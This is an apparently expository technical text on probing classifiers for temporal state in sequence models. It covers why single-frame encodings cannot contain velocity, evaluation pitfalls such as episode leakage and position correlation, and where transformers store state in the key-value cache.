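# Single-Frame and Sequence-Conditioned Probes of Temporal State in Sequence Models

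## Frames, hidden states and probes

In machine learning, a probe is a small model that researchers train to read a known quantity out of the internal vectors of a larger neural network, while the larger network stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice to two 2015 papers in which researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from word vectors. Researchers have since used probes on models of speech, video, board games and robot control. In those settings the quantity of interest changes over time, so researchers must choose which moment's vector to give the probe, or how many moments' vectors.

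A camera photographs a ball at the same spot on a table twice, once as it rolls left and once as it rolls right, with a shutter fast enough to leave no blur. The two photographs are identical, but the next photograph in each case will differ. Predicting it requires the ball's position and velocity, which together make up its *state*, the quantities that, along with future inputs such as a push, are enough to predict how a system continues. If the ball rolls behind a box, an observer can have at best a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the ball's possible positions and velocities given everything observed so far.

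Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, simulated the left-or-right case with a coasting ball, a pendulum, a cart carrying a pole and a robot arm. They started pairs of runs from the same configuration with opposite velocities, so the opening frames matched pixel for pixel and the later ones diverged.

### From a frame to a hidden state

A *sequence model* is a neural network whose input is an ordered series of elements. Each element, called a *time step* or frame, may be a video frame, an observation from a robot's camera, a move in a game, or a token (a word or piece of a word). Inside the model, each element becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors come in two kinds.

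A *frame encoding* is a vector that the model computes from one time step's input alone: z_t = E(o_t), where o_t is the observation at step t and E is the encoder. The two photographs of the ball, one moving left and one moving right, are identical, so they yield the same z_t, and no probe can recover the direction of motion from it. The textual counterpart is a static word embedding, which gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

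A *contextual hidden state*, h_t, is the model's internal vector at position t, computed using information from other steps. A causal model uses only earlier steps, while a bidirectional model, such as the text model BERT, uses the whole sequence. The two balls have different histories (one came from the right, the other from the left), so their hidden states at the moment of the photograph can differ too, depending on what the model learned to compute.

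Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out its parts in full. In a causal transformer, step t goes roughly like this:

1. The model converts the input at step t into a starting vector, which usually also encodes the position t.
2. At each layer, learned matrices turn the current vector into a *query* q_t, a *key* k_t and a *value* v_t.
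3. *Attention* compares the query with the keys of steps 1 to t. Step j gets the weight exp(q_t · k_j / √d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all steps up to t, where d is the length of the key. The layer averages the values v_1, …, v_t with these weights, maps the result back to full size and adds it to the vector at position t.
4. A small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) transforms that vector without consulting any other position, and the layer adds the output to the vector as well.
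5. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position t into a prediction of the next element.

A real layer runs several attention "heads" in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and sums their outputs. The *residual stream* at any layer is the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far.

Keys and values from earlier steps never change in a causal model, so implementations store them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. At step t, the model computes only the new key and value and reads the earlier ones from the cache, as *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. The cache therefore carries much more information into step t + 1 than the vector at position t does.

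The starting vector in step 1 is a frame encoding, and the first attention operation makes it contextual. This happens in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input is a list of moves, one token per move, with no picture of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a probe to predict which squares were empty from the vector at the current move. The probe was right 76.8% of the time before the first attention operation and 98.9% of the time immediately after it, once attention had added information from earlier moves.

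### How a probe works and how to score it

To build a probe, a researcher runs the frozen model on many sequences and records pairs (h_t, s_t), where s_t is the known value of the quantity at step t. The researcher fits a map g on part of the data to bring g(h_t) as close as possible to s_t, then tests whether g(h_t) still approximates s_t on the held-out data.

When the data are sequences, the test set should consist of whole sequences. Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so a probe can otherwise score well by memorizing a training frame next to the test frame. When Zhang and colleagues split their data frame by frame, a velocity probe reached an entirely spurious R² of about 0.86. Splitting by episode removed the effect.

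A *linear probe* has the form g(h) = Wh + b, so each output is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. A *multilayer probe* adds one or more hidden layers between input and output, for instance g(h) = W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For categories such as "left" and "right", a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. A *single-frame probe* receives the vector at one time step, while a *sequence-conditioned probe* receives the vectors from a *window* of k consecutive steps, h_{t−k+1}, …, h_t, with or without information about their order.

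For numerical quantities, the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions explain. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so always guessing the mean scores 0. If leftward and rightward motion are equally common and equally fast, the best least-squares guess from the shared photograph is a velocity of zero, which is also the mean, and R² is 0. On held-out data, R² can be negative, typically because the probe fitted noise.

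Some papers instead of R² report the correlation r between prediction and truth, which ignores errors of scale. If velocities average zero, a probe that always predicts double the true velocity has r = 1 and R² = 0. The two measures are therefore not directly comparable, even when they appear in neighbouring tables, as in *Frozen in a Frame*. For velocity in that paper's small cart-and-pole model, r is 0.302, so the probe's predictions explain about 9% of the variance even after the best possible rescaling.

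Researchers also need a baseline for a probe's score. The *shuffled-label control* trains the same probe on labels shuffled across inputs, which shows what it scores when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. In one set of velocity tests by Zhang and colleagues, these chance scores ranged from about −0.001 to −0.077 depending on the task, so zero is not always the right baseline.

The way labels are shuffled in a control also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a vector's original position. To control for this, the paper shuffles labels only among vectors from the same position. All 50 of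 its main probes still beat this stricter control.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, which shuffling does not. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could solve the task only by memorising. On real part-of-speech tags, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise, which is the main reason many researchers try a linear probe first.

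### Present, easy to read, used

When a probe for velocity succeeds, people often write that the model "represents" or "knows" velocity. This can mean three different things, each of which needs different evidence.

*Presence* means that the vector carries information about the quantity, so that some function, however complex, could recover it. The frame encoding of the ball provably lacks the direction of motion, because identical frames give identical vectors whichever way the ball is moving. Such a proof is seldom available for contextual hidden states, where a failed probe is weak evidence of absence because a different probe might have succeeded.

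Information is *accessible* when a simple probe can recover it. A network can make information more accessible without adding any. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example in PatchTST, a forecasting model whose tokens are short stretches of a time series. The model's first operation already gives different stretches different vectors, so later layers cannot add information about a stretch's own values. As expected, a multilayer probe reaches its highest score at that first stage. Any later gain in a linear probe's score comes from rearranging information that was already there.

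Results from OthelloGPT show that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how its labels are defined. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty from one position's hidden state reached at most 75.0% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most common answer for that square at that point in the game. A multilayer probe reached 98.7%, so the information was present but seemed hard to read. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and a linear probe reached 99.6%. The colours swap roles at every move, so converting "mine" to "black" requires combining the square's label with whether the step is odd or even, which a hidden layer can do but a linear map cannot.

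*Use* means that the model's own output depends on the information. A probe score can't establish this, because the probe is a separate model fitted afterwards. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes a more direct demonstration, in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied. The property was therefore useless for the task, but probes could still learn to recover it.

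A high probe score also doesn't measure how much the information contributes to the vector. In the speech model wav2vec2, linear probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) argue that these two figures don't establish which feature contributes more.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the vector and observing the output. In OthelloGPT, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to flip a disc in the model's internal board. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without this change. This is strong evidence that the model relies on what the probe found, but it may not rely on that alone, because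 towards the end of a game it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board.

### Two meanings of "single-frame"

"Single-frame" can describe the input to the encoder or the input to the probe, and the two can differ even within one system. LeWorldModel (LeWM) is a *world model*, a model that predicts how an environment evolves, here under an agent's actions. Its encoder turns each camera frame into a vector separately. Its predictor then receives up to three of those vectors, along with the actions, and predicts the next vector. The term "single-frame" therefore describes LeWM's encoder but not its predictor.

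Zhang and colleagues used linear probes to predict position and velocity from LeWM's frame encodings in four benchmark tasks. The R² was about 0.94 to 0.98 for position but slightly below zero for velocity in every task, even when the probe received three consecutive encodings instead of one. The three-encoding result seems odd, because one can estimate velocity by subtracting successive positions. Noise may explain it. An R² of 0.95 leaves a typical position error of about 22% of the standard deviation, which would obscure the displacement of an object that moves much less than that between frames.

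Other researchers start from models whose vectors already mix time steps. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) probes two families of video-language models, which process many frames together. Each probe takes the residual stream averaged over one frame's tokens and predicts that frame's number in the video. In the Qwen3-VL models, the best probes were right 81% to 83% of the time. When the frames were shuffled, accuracy on the original frame number fell to 2% or less. The averaged vector therefore apparently encoded the frame's position in the input, and little about when its contents had happened.

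In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) average over every patch of every frame in a clip of a rolling ball, then use a probe to read the ball's speed and direction from the result. The probe receives a single vector, but it belongs with the probes that draw on many steps because that vector pools the whole clip. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) raises a difficulty with this kind of result, because a probe on a whole-video representation could recover speed from a pattern of successive positions even if the representation doesn't encode speed itself.

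| Input to the encoder | Input to the probe | Example | Can the probe tell left from right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | One step | Zhang and colleagues: one LeWM encoding | No, the two vectors are identical |
| One frame | Several steps | Zhang and colleagues: three consecutive LeWM encodings | In principle, if the probe itself compares positions |
| Several frames | One step | *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*: one frame's averaged vector | Only if the model has put the motion into that vector |
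| Several frames | Several steps | Joseph and colleagues: average over a whole clip | In principle, from encoded motion or from successive positions |

Let h_1, …, h_t be the vectors a model has produced up to step t, and let s_t be the state it has to track. Which parts of s_t can some probe g recover from h_t alone, and for which models? When a probe on the window h_{t−k+1}, …, h_t does better, did the model or the probe compute the extra information?

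## What the encoding of a single frame cannot contain

A ball rolling left and a ball rolling right can produce identical photographs, so a single photograph can't show which way the ball is moving. Zhang and colleagues generalise this to a proposition about every encoder that reads one frame at a time. The proof takes two lines, but it takes longer to work out when the premises hold and what a probe can still recover when they do.

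### Two premises and a two-line proof

Let q_t be the *configuration* of a scene at step t, meaning the positions and angles of everything in it, and let v_t be the velocity, the rate at which q_t changes.

One premise, *instantaneous rendering*, is that the image depends only on the configuration, so o_t = g(q_t), where g is the camera or the drawing program. This holds in a simulator that draws the scene at one instant, without motion blur, overlaid exposures or an on-screen speed readout. The other premise, *single-frame encoding*, is that the encoder receives only the current frame, so z_t = E(o_t). E can be any function a network could compute, so the network's size and training don't matter.

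1. Combining the premises gives z_t = E(g(q_t)) = h(q_t), so the configuration fixes the encoding.
2. If some probe φ recovered the velocity, then v_t = φ(z_t) = φ(h(q_t)), and the configuration would fix the velocity too. If the same configurations occur with different velocities, no such φ exists.

The same substitution shows that z_t is independent of v_t *given* q_t, because a known configuration has only one possible encoding.

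Step 2 has exceptions. The tip of a clock's second hand moves at a constant rate, so its position determines its velocity. The same is true of a planet that always follows the same orbit in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases from their simulated ball, pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks by drawing starting positions and velocities independently. In other cases, a single frame determines only part of the velocity. If every run of a frictionless pendulum has the same energy, the angle determines the speed (fast at the bottom, slow near the ends of the swing) but not the direction, because the pendulum passes through each angle both ways.

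The proposition covers every possible probe, but Zhang and colleagues fitted only linear velocity probes to LeWM. In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a version of LeWM on videos of a motor-driven pendulum and tested it with a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour probe (which averages the labels of the 25 most similar training vectors) and a multilayer probe. All three read the angle from one frame's encoding to within about 0.02 radians, roughly one degree. For angular velocity, their R² values were −0.014, −0.103 and −0.011, respectively.

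### The best prediction averages over velocities

The proposition limits how well a world model can predict the next encoding from one frame. Suppose a ball is at position 0 and moves one unit per step, left or right with equal probability, and the encoding is the ball's position. The next encoding is −1 or +1. A model that predicts c has an average squared error of ½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² = c² + 1, which is smallest at c = 0. The model with the lowest error therefore predicts that the ball stays where it is, even though the ball always moves.

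In general, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, so for a predictor that receives the current encoding z and an action a,

pred*(z, a) = E[z_{t+1} | z_t = z, a_t = a] = Σ_v P(v | z, a) · E[z_{t+1} | z, v, a],

with an integral in place of the sum when velocities are continuous. The predictor averages over all the velocities that remain possible. This is the first corollary of Zhang and colleagues, and more data or a larger predictor won't change it. The action is a possible way round it, because P(v | z, a) also depends on a. If the training data came from a controller that brakes whenever the object moves fast, a braking action gives some of the velocity away.

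The corollary applies only to predictors that receive a single encoding. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), which introduced LeWM, gives the predictor three encodings in Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, and in OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. It gives the predictor one encoding in TwoRoom, where a dot travels between two rooms. A predictor that receives three encodings can estimate velocity from the changes between them. The proposition still applies to each of those encodings and to the encoding the predictor learns to match.

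The same limit applies to goal images. LeWM plans by searching for actions whose predicted final encoding is close to the encoding of a photograph of the goal. A photograph can't show how fast the object should be moving when it arrives, so the planner has no basis for choosing one velocity over another. The pendulum results of Yalovetzky and colleagues are consistent with this. With a one-frame encoder, LeWM reached 80.0% of goals defined by angle but only 18.4% of goals defined by velocity. A policy that applied no torque reached 24.0% of the velocity goals.

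### Blur, several frames and recurrence

Real cameras do not capture a scene instantaneously. The shutter stays open for a while, so moving objects blur, and the blur reveals part of their velocity. The length of the streak gives the speed and its angle gives the line of travel, but the streak does not show which way the object moved along that line. This is because a blurred photograph is an average of instantaneous images over the exposure, and an average does not depend on their order. A ball that crosses the same stretch of table leftwards or rightwards passes through the same positions in opposite orders, so it leaves the same streak. A camera that scans the image row by row can reveal more, because a fast-moving object then appears slanted, and the slant depends on the direction.

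An encoder that reads several frames violates the other premise. Velocity is approximately (q_t − q_{t−1})/Δt for two configurations Δt apart, so the proof no longer rules out recovering it, though it may still not be easy to read from a trained encoder. TI-JEPA, a model by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a position code computed from one frame alongside a motion code computed from the differences between three successive position codes. A linear probe on this motion code, with a small convolutional encoder, gave the correlation of 0.302 mentioned earlier for cart-and-pole velocity. Making that encoder about thirteen times larger gave 0.298, while switching to a vision transformer gave 0.910. The transformer run also used larger images and a different training recipe, so the architecture may not account for the whole gain.

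The proposition also does not cover recurrent world models such as PlaNet and Dreamer. They update a vector with each new frame and action, so the vector can depend on the entire history. Zhang and colleagues tried a limited form of recurrence, in which a small recurrent network inside the predictor processed three frame encodings. They probed the single-frame encodings for velocity and found correlations of −0.037, −0.008 and +0.037 on their three tasks. The proposition already implied this result, because the encoder still received one frame at a time. They did not probe the recurrent vector, so the result does not show how much information about velocity it contained.

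### Velocity that goes along with position

The encoding is independent of velocity *given the configuration*. It need not be independent of velocity in a dataset. Where position and velocity are correlated, a probe can read the position and guess the velocity from it:

- An object is at q = +1 or q = −1 equally often, and 80% of the time its velocity is −q, otherwise +q.
- The average velocity at q is −0.8q + 0.2q = −0.6q, so a probe that outputs −0.6q scores R² = 0.36, and its sign is right 80% of the time.

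The frames in this example contain no information about velocity beyond what position provides, yet the probe scores well above chance because position and velocity are correlated. A shuffled-label control wouldn't reveal this, since shuffling also destroys that correlation. The appropriate baseline is a probe that predicts velocity from the true configuration.

Such correlations are likely wherever a script or a trained agent produced the data. In the TwoRoom dataset that Maes and colleagues describe, the dot heads for the door and then for its target, so its heading is correlated with its location. Zhang and colleagues included a position-only baseline in their tests of the released LeWM models. True position predicted about 7.7% of the variance in the TwoRoom dot's velocity, 7.7% for the Push-T block, 3.0% for the cube in OGBench-Cube, and under 1% for the other quantities.

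These figures are hard to reconcile with the velocity probes on LeWM's encodings, which all scored just below zero. If a linear probe can read position from an encoding with an R² of about 0.95, and a linear function of position explains 7.7% of the velocity variance, then a linear probe on the encoding should explain about 7% of that variance. Perhaps the two sets of probes differed, for example in how strongly they were regularised. The proposition doesn't depend on the explanation, but the near-zero scores now seem to be weaker evidence for it.

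The appendix of *LeWorldModel* contains a much larger discrepancy. Maes and colleagues probed single embeddings from three world models for the joint velocities of the robot arm in OGBench-Cube. LeWM and PLDM learn their encoders from the task videos, whereas DINO-WM uses DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on about 124 million images.

| Model | Correlation, linear probe | Correlation, multilayer probe |
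|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.763 | 0.852 |
| PLDM | 0.115 | 0.536 |
| LeWM | 0.095 | 0.386 |

Maes and colleagues suggest that DINO-WM does better because large-scale pretraining gave it richer visual knowledge. Pretraining can make the details of a configuration easier to decode, but under the two premises it can't add velocity information to a still image. No function of the image can correlate with velocity more strongly than the best function of the configuration. If the correlation of 0.852 is sound, configuration must account for roughly 73% (0.852²) of the variance in joint velocity in this dataset.

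A probe could infer the arm's motion from a single frame because a scripted routine generated the data. If the arm usually descends when its open gripper is above the cube and rises when the gripper has closed around it, a still image gives a good idea of how the joints are moving. On this reading, DINO-WM's features describe the pose in more useful detail, and the multilayer probe infers the motion from the pose.

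Leakage between training and test frames could also raise the score. In describing their probing, Maes and colleagues don't say whether they held out whole episodes, and a large embedding such as DINO-WM's makes neighbouring frames easier to memorise. The position-only baseline of Zhang and colleagues suggests leakage, because its R² for joint velocity on the same task is only 0.002. This evidence is inconclusive, since a linear function of the coordinates can miss a strong but curved relationship. A better test would train a multilayer probe on the true configuration and score it on unseen episodes. If that probe matched DINO-WM's score, correlation would be enough to explain the score. If DINO-WM still did clearly better, either a premise is false or DINO-WM's score reflects leakage.

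The linear probe for DINO-WM is also weaker than its correlation of 0.763 makes it look. Squaring that correlation would suggest an R² of 0.58, but comparing the probe's mean squared error of 0.792 with the 1.021 of LeWM's nearly useless probe implies an R² of about 0.2.

### Identical frames with opposite velocities

Zhang and colleagues built a test from their pairs of runs, which share a configuration q, and therefore a current frame, but have velocities v and −v. Correlation with position can't help a probe on this test. The probe in the numerical example above, which was right 80% of the time, would get exactly one run in each pair right.

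Models that read several frames also need a plausible past for each run. In a frictionless system, simulating forwards from q with velocity −v and reversing the order of the frames gives a past that arrives at q with velocity v. Each model then predicts the future with no actions and no further frames. Two scores compare the predictions with the simulator's results. The *branch-separation ratio* is the distance between the model's two predicted futures divided by the distance between the two true ones. It is 0 when the predictions coincide and 1 when they are the right distance apart. *Sign accuracy* is how often the predictions separate in the right direction, where chance is 50%.

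A predictor that received only the current encoding had a ratio of exactly zero in every setting. Any deterministic network, trained or not, returns the same output for the same input, so this result is a check that the code works. It isn't evidence for the theory, although Zhang and colleagues treat its repetition as support. The informative results come from the models with access to motion. Where the table gives two values, they come from two training runs.

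| Task and encoder | Ratio, predictor with three frame encodings | Ratio, TI-JEPA | Sign accuracy, TI-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting ball, small convolutional | 0.894 | 0.662 | 99.5% |
| Pendulum, small convolutional | 1.117 | 1.071 | 62.5% |
| Cart and pole, small convolutional | 0.208 | 1.152 | 83.5% |
| Pendulum, vision transformer | 1.601 / 3.608 | 1.172 / 1.895 | 44.7% / 62.0% |
| Cart and pole, vision transformer | 0.080 / 0.318 | 0.205 / 0.443 | 21.3% / 22.7% |
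| Two-joint arm (Reacher), vision transformer | 0.057 | 2.166 | 52.5% |

On the coasting ball, TI-JEPA's predictions separate by about two thirds of the right distance and nearly always in the right direction. Since the position code is the same for both runs, the difference must come from the motion code. The predictor with three frame encodings also separates the runs, although no single input contains velocity. The recurrent variant does too, with ratios of 0.624 on the ball, 1.071 on the pendulum and 0.689 on the cart and pole, but retraining it cut the cart-and-pole ratio to 0.091.

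The results are much less convincing with the vision transformer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sign accuracy is at or below chance in several cases. They attribute the disagreement between the two pendulum runs to noise and mention an unresolved problem with the sign convention. Noise can't explain the cart-and-pole accuracy of 21.3%. With 150 pairs, the standard error at chance is about 4 percentage points, so this result is seven standard errors below chance. Either the model has learned the direction backwards or the scoring has reversed it.

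The Reacher results show why the ratio should be read together with sign accuracy. TI-JEPA's ratio of 2.166 is 38 times that of the three-frame predictor, the largest margin in the paper, but its predicted futures separate more than twice as far as they should and in no reliable direction. Its position error was also larger, at 0.230 compared with 0.041. A linear probe could not recover the true angular velocity from the motion code either. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, in which random torques change the velocity too quickly for the frame rate. They tried a shorter interval between frames, but the probes then could not recover the arm's position either, so the explanation remains untested.

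Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on the released LeWM model for Push-T. The ratio was 0.0087 and sign accuracy was 47.5%, even though the true futures ended more than 230 pixels apart. This predictor reads three encodings, so the corollary doesn't require this result. The training data are a more likely cause. Push-T normally has the strongest damping its physics engine allows, and they turned it off only for this test. The model was therefore trained on data in which objects stop as soon as nobody pushes them, and for that data it is correct to predict that the block will stay put.

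### Several frames without their order

An encoder that reads several frames can still fail to capture the direction of motion. Yalovetzky and colleagues found a clear example in a three-frame encoder that they built for their LeWM baseline. The result doesn't apply to the released LeWM or to the main version of their own model, LeHami, because both encode frames one at a time. This version of LeHami then estimates velocity from four successive encodings using a fixed formula.

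The three-frame encoder applies the same convolutional layers S to each frame and combines the results with the weights a, b, a:

m = a·S(o_{t−1}) + b·S(o_t) + a·S(o_{t+1}).

All later layers see only m. The outer frames share a weight, so swapping them leaves m unchanged, and a clip played backwards gives the same vector as the original. If S varies smoothly with the pendulum's angle θ, and the pendulum moves by δ between frames, then

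m ≈ a·S(θ − δ) + b·S(θ) + a·S(θ + δ) ≈ (2a + b)·S(θ) + a·δ²·S″(θ).

The terms in δ cancel and the δ² term survives. The encoding therefore contains the speed but not the direction, much like a photograph with motion blur. This matches the measurements, in which probes recovered absolute angular velocity with an R² of 0.92 but did no better than guessing the mean for signed angular velocity. As long as each clip and its reversal are equally common, no probe of any kind can recover the sign.

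Training alone doesn't make the encoder include the direction of motion. The predictor receives three successive encodings and can use the changes between them to determine the direction, so the encoder can leave it out with little increase in prediction loss. The omission matters when a single encoding represents a goal. Giving the outer frames separate weights lets the encoder distinguish a clip from its reversal, and with that change, success on velocity goals rose from 47.3% to 80.0%.

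## Where a transformer keeps the state of a sequence

The proof about still images doesn't apply to a contextual hidden state h_t. This state can contain a ball's velocity, or the location of a chess piece that moved long ago, if the model learned to store it there. A transformer can also leave such information at earlier positions and retrieve it only when a prediction requires it. A probe on h_t then fails even though the model has the information.

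### The cache as the state

In Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), *Bottlenecked Transformers*, text generation is a repeated update of a state. Let C_t be the key-value cache after step t, covering all layers and positions, and let o_t be the final-layer vector at position t. Then

(C_t, o_t) = F(C_{t−1}, x_t), and p(x_{t+1}) = softmax(f(o_t)),

where F is the whole transformer and f is the output layer. Step t + 1 needs C_t and the new token x_{t+1}, but it doesn't need o_t. Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, so no later position can attend to the output of the last layer. That vector affects the rest of the text only through the token it helped to select. A probe on the final layer therefore reads something the model discards after one prediction.

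In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers each, every token adds 262,144 numbers to the cache, 64 times the size of one hidden state. Oomerjee and colleagues argue that training pushes the cache to keep more detail about the past than future predictions need, but their inequality only sets a minimum on how much information the cache must hold for a given accuracy. A simpler reason to expect surplus detail is that the first layer's keys and values come directly from the tokens, so the cache nearly always identifies the whole input, whatever the training.

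The architecture determines what the cache records about order. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (Blumer, Kumar et al., 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer without position information. This model's predictions depend only on the last token and on how often each token has occurred, so reordering the earlier tokens does not change them. In deeper models, the keys and values stored for a token depend on what came before it, so two occurrences of the same token leave different entries, and token counts no longer describe the history.

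### Fifty digits and a query

Suppose a prompt lists 50 keys, K1 to K50, each followed by a random digit. After several hundred filler tokens, the prompt gives one key, say K17, and the model must give its digit. The keys are the same in every prompt, so only the digits carry information. Each digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so all 50 carry about 166 bits.

A transformer can solve this with two uses of attention:

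1. At each digit, a head in an early layer attends to the preceding token and copies the key's name into the digit's vector. The vector at the 17th digit now contains both "K17" and the digit.
2. At the final K17, a head in a later layer finds the position whose vector contains "K17" and copies the digit from it.

The vectors at filler positions only have to predict more filler, and no later step uses them. A probe for K17's digit on one of these vectors may score 10%, which is chance, even though the model answers every query correctly. At the final position, a probe could recover the digit for K17 but perhaps none of the other 49 digits.

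Each filler vector could hold all 50 digits, since its 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each can store 65,536 bits. The vectors lack the digits because the task doesn't require a copy there. All 50 digits are still part of the state at every filler position, because the next query could be for any of them, and they are stored in the cache at the positions of the original pairs.

A recurrent network carries only one fixed-size state from step to step, so anything it remembers about the sequence must be in that state. We can test what the state holds by copying it 50 times after the filler and giving each copy a different query. If all 50 answers are right, the state determines all 50 digits and must hold at least 166 bits. The same test on a transformer copies the whole cache, so it shows that the cache holds the digits but not what any single vector holds.

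Pretrained language models show a similar pattern. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the vector at the final "the". Probes trained to predict which box held each object stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 0.12. Probes trained to predict whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase reached nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, the scores are roughly 0.2 and 0.8.

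Other probes could decode which objects the text had mentioned. The final vector therefore seems to list the mentioned objects but specify the contents of only the queried box. Tang and colleagues also probed the phrases describing each operation and could not decode the affected box's updated contents from them. All of these probes were linear, so the other boxes' contents could still be encoded nonlinearly.

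*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) reports a wider gap between task accuracy and probe accuracy in a very small transformer. The task had an intermediate state with 16 possible values, but training rewarded only the final answer. The model answered all 4,096 held-out examples correctly. Linear probes at 20 locations (five positions after each of four layers) identified the intermediate state at most 23.8% of the time. A probe for the state's remainder modulo 8 reached 45.5%. Two of the 16 values share each remainder, so using this probe and guessing between the two values would identify the full state about 22.8% of the time, close to the 23.8% observed. Probes for distinguishing between states with the same answer scored 50.4%, roughly chance. The model may reach the answer without computing the full intermediate state.

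### Features computed in advance

The loss at position t scores only the prediction of the next token. But later positions attend to position t, so training also adjusts the computation there to reduce later losses. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i is the copy of the weights used at position i, the total gradient is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, and those with j > i improve later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call it *pre-caching* when a model computes features at one step that are useful only at later steps. They call the alternative *breadcrumbs*, where features that help with the current prediction happen to help later as well. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot change what earlier positions compute.

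They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each step n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch. It must output x_n if the switch is off, or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing sin(10x_n) at step n does not help with that step's output, but it leaves a later step with only an addition to do. Using linear probes, they found that an ordinary two-layer transformer computed the sine at step n, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines went unused. Its normalised loss in that setting was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

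On ordinary text, by contrast, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version with no access to earlier positions scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models pass forward. However, the myopic penalty grew with size in models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so it may not stay small in current language models, which are much larger.

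Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger penalty in tiny models trained on children's stories, 3.29 compared with 2.53. Their version of myopic training may be harsher because it blocks later losses from adjusting the matrices that produce keys and values for earlier positions, whereas Wu and colleagues let those matrices keep learning. Some of the penalty could therefore come from poorly trained attention.

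Rofin and colleagues also identify *circuit sharing*. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, a feature that is useful at some positions tends to appear at others too. They looked for its effects in OthelloGPT, where some squares have no influence on which moves are legal next. Linear probes read those squares less accurately than the relevant ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. An average probe score for the whole board hides this difference. They also traced the training updates and found that the loss on the immediate next move had no detectable effect on how the model represented the irrelevant squares. The training signal for those squares came from later losses and from shared weights.

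A vector that predicts tokens several steps ahead is not necessarily evidence of planning. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict later tokens from single vectors in Gemma 2 2B, a language model. They then measured which features, when removed, mainly changed the model's later predictions and which mainly changed the next one. The maps relied less on the features that mainly affected later predictions, so the vectors seem to predict distant tokens largely through features the model uses to predict the next token.

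### State that moves to deeper layers

Some tasks seem to require step-by-step updates, s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where each new state depends on the last. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a transformer's depth limits how many of these updates it can make. If s_{t−1} first appears in the output of layer ℓ, the earliest layer that can combine it with x_t is layer ℓ + 1. Each updated state therefore sits at least one layer deeper than the one before, so a 32-layer model can make at most 32 such updates.

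For a model that works this way, no single layer is the right one to probe at every time step. A probe on layer 10 might read the current state after five updates but only an outdated version after fifteen. Averaging accuracy over positions could make the model appear to track the state moderately well throughout, so accuracy should be plotted by layer and by number of updates.

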